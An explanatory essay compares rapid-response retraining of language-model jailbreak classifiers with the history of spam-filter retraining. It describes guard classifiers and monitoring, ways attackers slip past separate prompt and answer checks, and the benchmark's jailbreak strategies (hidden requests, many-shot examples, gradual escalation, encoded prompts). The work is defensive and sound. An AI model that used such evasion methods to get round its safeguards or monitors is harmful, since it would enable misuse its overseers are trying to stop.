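# Patching language model safeguards after attacks, compared with retraining spam filters

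## Spam filters, jailbreaks and what it means to defend by reacting

A spam filter is a program that decides which incoming emails to deliver and which to set aside. In the late 1990s engineers began to build filters that learned to do this from examples of mail people had already sorted. In the 2000s they kept the filters useful by retraining them on the spam that got through. Spam never went away, but it became a tolerable nuisance for most people.

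Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, face a similar problem. They train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with making a biological weapon, and add filters to catch what the training misses. Some users look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past both the training and the filters. In 2024 researchers proposed a defense called rapid response, in which a company watches for new jailbreaks and, after seeing a few examples of one kind, retrains its filters to block the rest of that kind. AI companies have since adopted versions of it. The experience with spam makes the idea sound promising, and both practices have the same main component, a text classifier.

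### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A text classifier scores how likely a piece of text is to belong to a category such as spam, usually from 0 to 1. The operator sets a threshold, and the system blocks text that scores above it.

Developers train a classifier on labeled examples instead of writing the scoring rule themselves. A learning procedure adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. A traditional safety classifier is trained on thousands of hand-picked safe and unsafe examples, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). The training doesn't include the written policy that the labelers followed, so the classifier has to infer it from what the unsafe examples have in common. The text it blocks therefore depends heavily on which examples its developers had.

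Many learning methods assume that the texts a classifier receives in use come from the same distribution as its training data. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) calls this the stationarity assumption. Ordinary drift, or change over time in what people send, already strains the assumption, and an attacker can break it on purpose by sending something the training data did not contain.

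A classifier makes a false positive error when it blocks a harmless item and a false negative error when it lets a harmful one through. Its false positive rate is the share of all harmless items that it blocks, and its false negative rate is the share of all harmful items that it lets through. The invented counts below show how one spam filter handles a day's 8,000 spam messages and 2,000 legitimate ones at two threshold settings.

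| | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Spam blocked | 7,200 | 7,840 |
| Spam let through | 800 | 160 |
| False negative rate | 10% | 2% |
| Legitimate mail blocked | 2 | 40 |
| Legitimate mail delivered | 1,998 | 1,960 |
| False positive rate | 0.1% | 2% |

Both columns use the same filter and the same scores. Lowering the threshold catches 640 more spam messages but also blocks 38 more legitimate ones, and most people would rather delete extra advertisements than lose a job offer. Retraining on better examples can reduce both kinds of error, while moving the threshold only reduces one by increasing the other.

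The rates also don't show how common the harmful items are. Suppose a language model receives a million prompts, 100 of them harmful, and its filter has the error rates in the left-hand column. The filter blocks 90 of the harmful prompts and about 1,000 harmless ones. Developers of such filters therefore argue over hundredths of a percent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, reports a system that flagged 0.05% of real user traffic, down from 0.38% for its predecessor.

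In their experiments, they first limited the effect on ordinary users by setting the threshold so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary ChatGPT conversations. They then measured how hard it was for hired testers to get past the classifier. A developer more worried about misuse can choose to block more harmless requests. When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the cybersecurity filters to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this band of requests a "safety margin".

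### What a jailbreak has to get past

Developers combine filters with other safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers, and detection of abuse after the fact. Anthropic lists nearly the same safeguards for Fable 5, plus controls on who may use what. This layering is usually called defense in depth, which the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes as a strategy to limit the damage when any single safeguard fails.

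The model's own training comes first. Developers train the model to decline dangerous requests, and a request that it declines needs no further filtering.

Guard classifiers are separate models that check a language model's prompts or answers and block some of them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used one guard for the prompt and another for the answer. A language model produces its answer in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each token the second guard estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate rises above a threshold, the system stops the answer. The estimate has to come early because the system cannot take back what the user has already seen.

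Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get past separate checks on the prompt and the answer by scattering a harmful request through innocent-looking material, or by having the model word its answer so that it looked innocent without the prompt. They replaced the two classifiers with one that scores the answer together with the prompt. To save computation, a later version runs a lightweight classifier on all traffic and passes only about a tenth of it to a more accurate one.

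The last layer, offline monitoring, checks stored conversations. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that offline monitors can be more accurate than guards that check answers live, because they have more time and computing power per conversation. They can't block an answer the user already has, but they can find jailbreaks that got past the guards, and a company needs those examples if it wants to retrain.

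Jailbreaks vary in what they give an attacker. Some only get the model to answer a request it would have refused out of caution, where the answer is probably harmless. Others unlock one specific harmful behavior. Developers most fear the universal jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that works across a wide range of harmful requests and so in effect removes the model's safeguards. Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks because a person without expertise who wanted to build a weapon would need reliable, detailed answers to many different questions, and could not easily tell a wrong answer from a right one.

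When someone finds a serious jailbreak, the guard is usually the quickest part to repair. It is typically smaller than the model it protects and has one narrow job. Changing the guard affects only what gets blocked, whereas changing the main model could affect its answers on any subject, so the developer has much more to test again before release. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), adjusting the classifiers often takes 1 to 10 days, while responding to attacks that require a new defensive technique or a change of architecture takes weeks to months.

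Some retraining takes longer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a new biology guard that took several weeks. Staff rewrote the rules for what to block, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained. This was a planned refinement to cut false positives, not a response to an attack, and Fable 5 stayed in service during the work.

Some changes need no training. An operator can immediately lower a classifier's threshold and accept more false positives. OpenAI also uses a guard model that reasons from a written policy it is given, so staff can update it by editing the policy, which is faster than retraining a classifier. The company acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still be more accurate.

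### Reactive and static defense

The designers of a static defense expect it to withstand attacks, including ones nobody has seen yet, without updates. The operators of a reactive defense improve it using examples of attacks they have seen. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed the reactive approach for language models because static defenses had a poor record. Attackers had publicly broken even some of the best ones within hours of release. A decade of research had also made little progress in protecting image classifiers from small changes to a picture that can fool them.

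Static defenses have improved since then. Sharma and colleagues tested a guarded model on jailbreak attempts that they had kept out of its training, and it refused more than 95% of them, compared with 14% without the guards. Hired testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the final system built by Cunningham and colleagues, and none found a jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers to all eight target questions. Expert testers outside that program did find universal jailbreaks for a slightly earlier version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Cunningham and colleagues also acknowledge that no defense is perfectly robust. If some attacks will always get through, even developers who favor static defenses need a plan for what to do afterwards.

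Blocking one known string is much weaker than reactive defense in this sense. An operator can refuse any prompt that contains the exact text of a known jailbreak, but an attacker can get past this filter by changing a few words. Peng and colleagues wanted to block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a handful of examples, which requires a classifier that also gives high scores to prompts nobody has sent yet if they use the same trick. They therefore tested their defenses on new attacks of each observed kind and on altered versions of that kind.

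The guards that Sharma and colleagues built are harder to classify. The researchers started from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the guard should block and allow. A language model wrote prompts and answers for each category. The researchers made more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreak techniques, and they had a language model invent further attacks from descriptions of existing ones. Then they trained the guards on the results. Rapid response trains a guard in almost the same way, using a language model to write large numbers of attacks for the training data, a step called jailbreak proliferation.

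Even so, Sharma and colleagues' method is static and rapid response is reactive. Sharma and colleagues prepared their attacks in advance, for a guard meant to handle any attack. In rapid response, the machine-written attacks are variants of a jailbreak that has already succeeded against the system in use. Peng and colleagues make the same distinction between their proposal and adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks against it, often before release. The distinction is slightly blurred, because the known techniques in the advance training data had once worked on some model, but a defense is reactive only if the developer changes it in response to an attack on that defense.

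By that test, the same guard can be proactive at first and reactive later. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with guards trained in advance, and it planned to reinforce them "within days to weeks" of discovering a new jailbreak. So the practical disagreement is over how much defenders can rely on reacting to attacks.

### The argument from spam

The case for optimism is that retraining filters after attacks kept spam tolerable. Like spam, jailbreaks are attacks on a text classifier by people who change their methods when blocked, so patching safeguards in response may keep the misuse of language models tolerable too.

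So far this is an analogy, and the shared features do not explain why reacting to attacks was good enough for email. The inference needs four more premises. Peng and colleagues discuss conditions close to the first three when they ask whether rapid response would work outside a benchmark. The fourth is familiar from older research on attacks against spam filters.

The first premise is that defenders notice attacks and patch them in time. The relevant period is the exposure window, from an attack's first successful use until an effective patch is in place. Retraining in ten days does little good if the attack went unnoticed for six months. "In time" means before the attacker has finished. Anthropic expects that a non-expert trying to build a weapon would need dozens of answers spread over weeks or months. If so, a patch within days could interrupt the project. Anthropic acknowledges some uncertainty,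 since a person might instead extract a complete plan quickly and carry it out without the model.

Reactive defense also depends on later attacks resembling earlier ones. Retraining a classifier on past attacks helps against future ones only to the extent that they share features the classifier can learn. If every new jailbreak were entirely different from earlier ones, each would open a new exposure window, and the defender would never get ahead, however fast the patches came.

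Then there is the harm that each miss does. Roughly, the damage from one kind of attack before the patch arrives is

successful uses per day × days in the exposure window × harm per use.

Each spam message that gets through does very little harm. If a million reach inboxes and each takes its reader three seconds, the total is about 830 hours, spread over so many people that hardly anyone minds. An email provider could therefore tolerate slow updates and many misses. The worry with AI is catastrophic misuse, in which someone uses a model to cause harm on a very large scale, such as with a biological weapon or an attack on critical infrastructure. A single success could do so much harm that fast patches and rare misses would not make up for it. Peng and colleagues accept that relying on rapid response alone may be inadequate where one malicious output can directly cause substantial harm.

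The fourth premise is that retraining does not itself do serious damage. A defender who learns from attacks is learning from material that attackers wrote, and Barreno and colleagues describe how a spammer could exploit this. The spammer could send messages designed to teach the filter, in its next round of training, to let a planned campaign through or to start blocking legitimate mail. Corrupting a classifier by planting examples in its training data is called poisoning. Retraining can also do damage when no one has tried to corrupt it. Anthropic retrained a Fable 5 guard in June 2026 to block one reported jailbreak, and the new guard flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

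## How spam filters learned from the mail they missed

Twenty users labeled their own mail by hand to train Microsoft's first spam filters, which then went many months without an update. Words such as "free" and "money" remained good signs of spam for a long time. As filters spread, Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman (2007) write in *Communications of the ACM*, spammers learned which words to avoid and which innocent ones to add, so Microsoft needed more and newer mail to train on. By 2007 its Hotmail service was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message they had received. It could train a new filter from scratch on over a million messages in about an hour.

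Other filters went through the same cycle, whether they ran on one person's computer or at a large provider. When a spam message scored below the threshold and reached an inbox, the recipient marked it as spam, and it entered the training data with that label. The system then recomputed its statistics on which words appear in spam and used them to filter later mail.

### A filter that counts words

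The best-known filter of this kind, from the programmer Paul Graham's *A Plan for Spam* (2002), is also one of the simplest. Graham had first spent six months writing rules by hand. A rule that looked for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam, but the last few percent were very hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate mail. He then wrote a program that counted words in about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. It read the whole of each message, including the headers, which record where it came from, and the formatting code. The code for bright red text was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term.

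For each word, the program estimates the probability that a message containing it is spam:

p = (b / B) / (b / B + 2g / G)

Here b is the number of times the word occurs in the spam collection, and B is the number of messages in that collection. g and G are the same counts for legitimate mail. Graham doubled g to reduce false positives, a setting he found by trial and error. The program keeps p between .01 and .99, so no word counts as certain proof. If b + 2g is less than 5, the program treats the word as new and sets p to .4, because an unfamiliar word is probably fairly innocent.

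To score a new message, the program takes the fifteen words whose p is furthest from .5 and combines them:

P = p₁p₂…p₁₅ / (p₁p₂…p₁₅ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₅))

The filter treats a message as spam if P, the estimated probability that it is spam, is above .9. The formula for P comes from Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, so filters like this became known as Bayesian filters. The formula is strictly correct only if words occur independently and half of all mail is spam. In *Plan for Spam FAQ*, Graham acknowledges both assumptions and argues that they do little harm in practice. His filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate ones, but he worried that his own mail, which was full of programming terms, might be unusually easy to tell from spam.

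Nobody has to write code to retrain such a filter. Graham proposed giving each user two delete buttons, one for spam and one for everything else. Every deletion adds a message to one of the two collections, which changes the counts in the first formula.

### One misspelled word

Suppose a filter with Graham's settings has learned from 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones. A short advertisement for home loans arrives, and its words have these invented spam probabilities: "mortgage" .99, "approved" .9, "lower" .8, "hi" .2 and "thanks" .2. The message scores .996, and the filter blocks it.

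The spammer now writes "m0rtgage", with a zero. The filter has never seen this word and gives it a p of .4. The rest of the message is unchanged, so the score is

(.4 × .9 × .8 × .2 × .2) / (.4 × .9 × .8 × .2 × .2 + .6 × .1 × .2 × .8 × .8) = .60

and the message reaches the inbox. The user reports it. One occurrence is still too few to count, so a second copy gets through, and so do the third, fourth and fifth. With the fifth report, b reaches 5. The word has never appeared in legitimate mail, so the formula gives 1, which the program cuts to .99. The sixth copy scores .996, exactly as the correctly spelled version did.

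The table also shows what happens if a friend has written to the user once about the "m0rtgage" ads. For simplicity, the other four words keep their probabilities, although the reports would raise those too.

| Reports of "m0rtgage" | Legitimate uses | Word's probability | Message's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0 | .40 | .60 | Delivered |
| 5 | 0 | .99 | .996 | Blocked |
| 5 | 1 | .71 | .85 | Delivered |
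| 9 | 1 | .82 | .91 | Blocked |

A single legitimate use raises the number of reports needed from five to nine. This protects ordinary mail but makes the filter slower to react.

The disguise can even make a word more incriminating than it was before. Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, reports that his filter gave "Viagra" a spam probability of .9848 and "V1agra" one of .9998. People sometimes use the correct spelling in legitimate mail, but hardly anyone but a spammer uses the other. (Graham notes that the gap would be smaller for most people, because much of his own mail was about spam.)

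The filter has still learned only one spelling, and "mortg@ge" would be new to it. *Tightening the net*, Carpinter and Hunt's survey of filtering methods, points out that a word can be disguised in too many ways for a standard filter to learn them all in a reasonable time. The survey describes a separate program for undoing disguises, which recovered "viagra" from 59 of 60 variants. Graham thought the filter would do well enough without such a program, because a spammer would have to be the first to use nearly every misspelling in a message to benefit, and each failed attempt would teach the filter another one.

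### Personal filters and shared filters

Graham wanted every user to have a separate filter, trained on that person's own mail. The words that most strongly suggest a message is innocent, such as friends' names and terms from work, differ from person to person, so a spammer can't easily guess them. The drawback is that each user has to do all the reporting for their own filter. In the example above, one person had to receive and report five copies. If five customers of a large provider report one copy each, a shared filter can block the message for everyone else.

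According to Google (2007), pressing the "Report Spam" button in Gmail adjusted the user's own filter, which could overrule the general one. The report also went into a shared system, which started blocking similar messages "pretty quickly" once many people had complained. If a spammer got around the whole system, staff saw the surge of reports almost immediately and began writing new code. They usually had a fix within a few hours, but sometimes it took days or weeks.

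These reports are free labels, but they are incomplete. *The War Against Spam* (Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, 2007) explains that many of Google's users rarely or never press the button, and that those who do are correcting the filter's mistakes, so few people confirm that it got a message right. If fewer than half of the recipients report a new kind of spam, and engineers count every unreported message as legitimate, most copies get the wrong label and retraining teaches the filter to let that spam through. Google used rules of thumb to choose which unreported messages to train on, along with learning methods that need labels for only a few examples. Hotmail avoided part of this problem by asking volunteers about particular messages instead of waiting for complaints.

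Mail servers can also share reports as fingerprints. A program computes a short code from each reported message and sends it to other mail servers, which block any message with the same code. Two different messages almost never have the same code, so false positives are very rare. But Carpinter and Hunt note that spammers can get messages through before anyone reports them and the fingerprints spread. A spammer can also add random characters to each copy so that the codes differ. Developers responded with fingerprints that still match after small changes. One design used a 256-bit code and counted two messages as the same if their codes differed in at most 74 bits.

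*Scalable Centralized Bayesian Spam Mitigation with Bogofilter* (Blosser and Josephsen, 2004) describes how VHA, an alliance of American hospitals with more than 2,000 email accounts, tried both shared fingerprints and a statistical filter. The fingerprints blocked 30% of incoming mail, but users noticed no difference, and complaints about offensive spam rose. In April 2003 the company installed a statistical filter with a single word list for everyone. Staff had first sorted more than 220,000 messages and discarded about half, which were automatic notices. The company estimated that the filter blocked 98 to 99% of spam for more than a year, and staff removed all their other spam filters. Users reported only two legitimate business messages blocked, even though the company buys medical supplies and receives legitimate mail about Viagra. At least in an organization of that size, the method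 worked without a separate filter for each person.

### What retraining did against evasion

Spammers can add innocent words to a message as well as hide suspicious ones. Random words rarely help. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, the filter developer John Graham-Cumming (2006) recalled a test of his own in which only 0.04% of spam padded with random words got through. He had more success when he could learn which messages had arrived, but he needed to send 10,000 messages to one user to find a small set of words that worked. Sending that many messages is impractical for reaching a single mailbox, but much more attractive when the same filter protects millions of mailboxes.

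Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how much well-chosen words could weaken shared filters. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail volunteers had labeled before May 2004. One used naive Bayes, the family of methods that includes Graham's filter. The other used maximum entropy, which adjusts all the word weights together to separate spam from legitimate mail. They tested both on 10,000 messages that different users received in the first week of May. They chose a high false positive rate, 10%, partly because some of the volunteers' labels were wrong.

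An attacker with no access to the filter can compare public collections of spam and ordinary English to guess which words lower a message's spam score. An attacker with an account on the service can send test messages and see which get through. The table gives the number of added words it took to get half of the blocked spam past each filter, with the number of test messages in brackets.

| How the attacker chose the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
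|---|---|---|
| Educated guesses | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Quick testing | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Thorough testing | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes on ordinary mail, but an attacker who could test messages needed fewer words to beat it. It gave some words very large weights, so an attacker gained more by finding them. When Lowd and Meek limited the weights, each attack needed 60 to 100% more words. The filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes, and they expected that limiting the weights further would make it less accurate on ordinary mail.

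They then tried retraining the filters. They split the 10,000 test messages in half and disguised the spam in one half, adding innocent words until each message got through or had 100 extra words. They added this half to the training data, giving it extra weight, and tested the new filters on the other half. Before retraining, naive Bayes had blocked 63 to 87% less spam under attack, and maximum entropy more than 99% less. The retrained filters blocked almost exactly as much disguised spam as the originals had blocked of ordinary spam, and at worst 0.15% less.

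Lowd and Meek also considered other defenses. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but a spammer can work the words into plausible sentences. A filter could also give inconsistent answers to confuse anyone testing it, but a spammer can send more tests and average the results. Frequent retraining was the only effective defense they found.

Lowd and Meek's experiment tested one round of attack and retraining, under conditions that favored the filter. The filter had thousands of correctly labeled examples of the attack, and the attacker did not search for new words to beat the retrained filter. Lowd and Meek write that they "assume (and hope!)" that a provider can retrain faster than spammers can find new word lists. Hotmail's figures suggest that a large provider often could, since training took about an hour and new labels came in every day. Goodman and colleagues also found that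 filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on mail even a few weeks old. The provider's lead could still be small, because spammers got around some of Hotmail's new techniques within a week.

The choice of retraining data also matters. Wittel and Wu (2004), in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, added 100 common English words to a short spam message in 1,000 different ways. One popular filter, SpamBayes, classified 943 of the versions as legitimate. After they trained it on the original message without the added words, it still accepted 735. A second filter, CRM114, caught every version from the start. Graham-Cumming notes that critics objected to the test because the messages had very little header information, which most filters rely on. Even so, the contrast with Lowd and Meek's result suggests that defenders need to retrain filters on the disguised messages.

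Graham-Cumming concluded from this research that providers should retrain regularly and give spammers no feedback on what gets through. Email programs can withhold some feedback by not loading remote images, since loading them shows the sender that someone has opened the message. Google chose not to sort the spam folder by score because spammers would have found the order useful. But anyone could open an account at a large provider, and Goodman and colleagues describe spammers who sent test messages to their own Hotmail accounts until they understood how to beat the filter. Large providers therefore depended even more on retraining.

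### The predictions of failure

The programmer Jeremy Bowers predicted in *Spam Filtering's Last Stand* (2002) that Bayesian filters would stop working within a year of becoming widely used. In a follow-up, *Arms Race*, he shortened this to three months after a major internet provider began using them.

Bowers argued that a spammer could train a filter too, and rewrite each message until it passed. The result would look like ordinary mail, perhaps a polite remark about a proposal followed by a link. A user who reported it would teach the filter that phrases such as "I think you should consider" were suspicious. The filter would then have to let such spam through or start blocking real mail. Bowers didn't think personal filters would help, reasoning in *Spam Filtering's Last Stand, Part Two* that they all have to accept the same core of everyday English. He guessed that a message written to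 pass an average filter would pass any particular person's at least 80 to 90% of the time.

Graham had imagined almost the same message. By August 2003 AOL, then a major internet provider, had released a Bayesian filter, and Graham was regularly receiving spam that consisted of a friendly line and a link. His filter still caught nearly all of it, and more than 99.7% of spam overall. The wording was innocent, but the headers usually contained signs of spam. The filter would also recognize any linked web address that had appeared in earlier spam.

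Bowers withdrew his prediction four years later, in a post titled *The War On Spam - I Was Wrong*. He still doubted that filters could survive well-chosen poisoning, but he had never seen anyone try the attack he would have written. He thought that spammers were not very capable, and that anyone clever enough to defeat the filters could find better-paid, legal work. This is probably only part of the answer, since some of the spammers at Hotmail were testing and adapting with care. But Lowd and Meek's results support Bowers on one point. Anyone willing to send a few thousand test messages could find an effective attack, so the success of spam filters depended partly on how much effort spammers put in.

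In *Will Filters Kill Spam?*, Graham (2002) hoped that good filters would make spam so unprofitable that people would stop sending it. Instead, spam grew from about 10% of all email in 1998 to as much as 80% in 2007, according to Goodman and colleagues, although filters kept most of it out of people's inboxes.

Jonathan Zdziarski, a developer who had believed in statistical filters, later complained in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?* (2008) that they had worked by themselves for several years and then sunk into "a cat and mouse game". Spammers had mostly given up trying to outwit the statistics and were attacking the parser, the part of the program that divides a message into words, which followed fixed rules that a programmer had written. If the sales pitch is in a picture, for example, the parser finds no words for the classifier to learn from.

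Retraining alone could not fix some of the filters' failures. Goodman and colleagues describe how spammers first linked to images on the web, which led many providers to block web images. Spammers then put the images inside the messages. When providers wrote software to recognize identical images, spammers made each copy slightly different. Most of the defenders' moves required new software, which may be why Google's fixes sometimes took weeks. Anthropic's estimates for its guard classifiers show a similar gap between adjustments and new techniques. Zdziarski's remedy was to have the parser also learn from experience how best to divide up a message.

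### Judging the sender

Defenses that look at where a message comes from have helped control spam. Graham's filter did this indirectly by counting the words in headers. It caught 99.5% of spam with less than 0.03% false positives, while a similar filter in an earlier study caught only 92% with 1.16% false positives. In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham thought the main reason was probably that the earlier researchers had ignored the headers, although they had also trained on only 626 messages.

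Blocklists, a more direct method, are shared lists of internet addresses known to send spam. A mail server can refuse a connection from a listed address before it receives any message. Carpinter and Hunt credit blocklists with stopping a great deal of spam using few resources, but warn that they also block many legitimate senders. Most lists were updated hourly, so some spammers sent tens of millions of messages from one address in the hour or so before it was blocked, then switched to another. Others rented computers that criminals had infected with viruses, in one case for $3 per computer per month.

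Reputation systems are more gradual. Google counted the spam and legitimate mail from each address and domain, using both its classifiers' decisions and the "Report Spam" button. It immediately marked mail from senders with very low reputations as spam. This defense is also reactive and learns from many of the same user reports as a content filter, but to escape it a spammer has to change the source of the mail instead of its wording.

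A sender's reputation helps a filter only if other people can't send mail in that sender's name. Authentication standards let a mail server check that a message really comes from the domain it names. They don't stop spam directly, because anyone can register a new domain and authenticate mail from it. When the SenderID standard came out in 2004, more spammers than legitimate senders used it at first. By 2007 almost 40% of legitimate mail complied, so filters could learn which senders to trust. Gmail began to require some form of authentication in 2022, and the number of unauthenticated messages its users received fell by 75%, according to Kumaran (2023), in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. Since February 2024 Gmail has also required anyone who sends its users 5,000 or more messages a day to authenticate them and make it easy to unsubscribe. Google's *Email sender guidelines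 FAQ* says that from November 2025, messages that break the rules face temporary or permanent rejection.

It is hard to say exactly how much of the success came from these measures. At VHA a retrained statistical filter did nearly all the filtering, but that was one company in 2003 and 2004, and most such filters relied heavily on headers. Large providers combined the methods, and Google's published rates cover all its defenses together. Learning from message content still makes a difference at Google, which in 2024 added a large language model trained on spam, phishing and malware. Wen (2024), in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, credits that model alone with blocking 20% more spam than before. The model also reviews 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day.

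According to Google's *Gmail* safety page, the service blocks nearly 10 million spam emails a minute, or about 14 billion a day, and stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing attempts and malware. If the filters miss one in a thousand, roughly 14 million still get through daily, or about one for every 170 of Gmail's 2.5 billion users.

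## Rapid response: blocking a kind of jailbreak from a few examples

In January 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, asked how a company could prevent catastrophic misuse of a model that people can still jailbreak. They did not want to count on a breakthrough in making models resist attacks. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly acknowledged that training a model to resist every jailbreak might not be possible.

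The argument in Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* depends on how many questions an attacker has to ask. Greenblatt and Shlegeris assume that a small group of non-experts would need at least hundreds of answers from a model to build a biological weapon. If so, the company doesn't have to block every harmful request. It only has to catch one, after which it can ban the user and call the FBI. Suppose staff can read the 0.1% of requests that an automated monitor finds most suspicious, and each harmful request has just a 5% chance of being among them. The chance of catching the user within 100 requests is

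1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%

This calculation assumes that each request has an independent chance of getting past the monitor. Greenblatt and Shlegeris accept that their plan fails if an attacker has a jailbreak that gets past the monitor every time, but they hope that anyone searching for one would get banned before finding it. A commenter on *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, the Alignment Forum's copy of the post, was less hopeful about future models. If a model knows more than human experts do, a handful of missed requests might be enough for an attacker to succeed.

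The post includes an early sketch of rapid response as an optional extra. An automated system would read the forums where people share jailbreaks, test the latest ones and generate new training data for the company's classifiers. Once staff approved the data, the company could use it immediately. The company could also search recent requests for anything resembling the reported jailbreak. Greenblatt and Shlegeris warned that the system would need protection against poisoning.

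Ten months later, Peng and colleagues built and tested the part of such a system that generates data and retrains the classifier.

### Turning one jailbreak into a thousand

Rapid response works much like retraining a spam filter, with one new step between labeling an attack and retraining the classifier.

Spam filters mostly learned from messages that people had really sent, and Graham's needed five reports to learn one misspelling. A large email provider gets that many quickly, because spammers send nearly the same message to millions of people. An AI company may see a new jailbreak only once or twice. Jailbreak proliferation makes up for the missing reports by having a language model write more examples:

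1. The company takes one jailbreak that worked and chooses a different harmful request from a list.
2. It gives both to a language model, which first summarizes the trick and then writes a new prompt that uses the same trick to make the other request.
3. It repeats this with many requests. Peng and colleagues made 1,000 attempts for each kind of jailbreak.
4. It adds the new prompts to the training data, along with harmless prompts for contrast.

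The request changes from one prompt to the next while the trick stays the same, which should lead the classifier to recognize the trick. If every example were about bombs, the classifier could fit its training data just by recognizing questions about bombs.

The generated prompts were of mixed quality. The model that wrote them, Llama 3.1 70B, had been trained to refuse work like this, so the researchers had to take steps to keep it from refusing. Many of its prompts also didn't ask for what they were supposed to. One was meant to request bomb-making instructions but instead requested a device to warn a community in an emergency. The training sets contained about 1,000 attack prompts per strategy, so the researchers seem to have kept nearly all of the failed prompts, including harmless requests labeled as attacks. The method still worked well, as the results below show.

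Lowd and Meek also generated training data when they retrained their spam filters, but their program could only add words to spam they already had. A language model can write entirely new attacks from a single example. However, these generated prompts are guesses about what attackers will send next, while user reports show what attackers are actually sending.

### Five ways to use the examples

Peng and colleagues compared five defenses, all of which used the generated prompts.

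| Method | What the defender prepares | What happens to a new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions | Text patterns written by a language model | The system blocks the prompt if any pattern matches |
| Fine-tuned guard | A guard classifier retrained on attacks and harmless prompts | The guard scores the prompt, and the system blocks high scores |
| Embedding classifier | A small classifier trained on numerical summaries of prompts | The classifier scores the summary of the prompt |
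| Few-shot guard | A searchable collection of attacks | The guard sees the five most similar attacks before it judges the prompt |
| Defensive suffix | Short reminders written by a language model | The system adds a reminder to the prompt before the main model reads it |

A regular expression is a search pattern that can match many similar pieces of text. For each attack, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write a pattern that matched the attack but not a collection of harmless prompts. The model had up to five tries, with feedback after each failure. This automates the kind of rule-writing that Graham gave up in 2002.

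The fine-tuned guard started as Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta with 8 billion parameters. It could already read ordinary language and recognize many harmful requests, so it had far less to learn than a spam filter that starts with no word counts. The researchers trained it in one pass over 10,000 to 12,000 prompts, half of them harmless. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones, so training takes less computation.

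An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Training a classifier on embeddings takes very little computing power. The researchers gave each harmless prompt five times the weight of an attack to discourage false positives.

The few-shot guard and the defensive suffix require no training. The few-shot guard is the same Llama Guard 2 with extra examples in its instructions. For the suffix, Claude wrote a reminder about the main model's principles and revised it until that model resisted the attack but still answered a similar harmless prompt.

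All five methods guard the model's input and don't inspect its answer. Peng and colleagues chose this approach because it adds little delay and lets users see an answer as the model writes it.

### The benchmark

The researchers built RapidResponseBench to compare the methods. It contains six attack strategies from earlier research, each with a variant that the defender never sees during training. The variants represent jailbreaks that attackers have modified after a company blocked the original.

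| Strategy | Unseen variant |
|---|---|
| Another model rewrites the request until it works | The same, with words disguised |
| The request hides inside a harmless-looking task | A different kind of task |
| The prompt asks for a warning in place of a refusal | An extra instruction added |
| The prompt contains many examples of harmful answers | More examples |
| The conversation moves gradually toward the harmful topic | The user's messages in code |
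| The request is in code | A different code |

The researchers ran each strategy on 100 harmful requests to produce examples for the defender. They used another 100 requests to test the defense against the known strategy and a third 100 to test it against the variant. No request appeared in more than one set, so a defense could not do well by memorizing requests. The models under attack were GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each protected by Llama Guard 2. Another language model judged whether each attack had produced a harmful answer.

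To measure the effect on ordinary users, the researchers also sent each defended model harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and counted the refusals.

The fine-tuned guard did best. With one example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on the known strategies and 93.6% on the variants, averaged across the models. If 500 of 1,000 attempts succeeded before the patch, about 2 would succeed after it with a known strategy and about 32 with a variant.

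Regular expressions also reduced the success of the known attack strategies more than fifteenfold after one example of each. They lost much more of their effectiveness against the variants, as did the embedding classifier. This is expected of regular expressions, since a variant may contain none of the text they match. The few-shot guard lost less of its effectiveness, and the defensive suffix sometimes worked better against the variants than against the original attacks. Most of the methods improved as the number of observed examples rose from one to 25.

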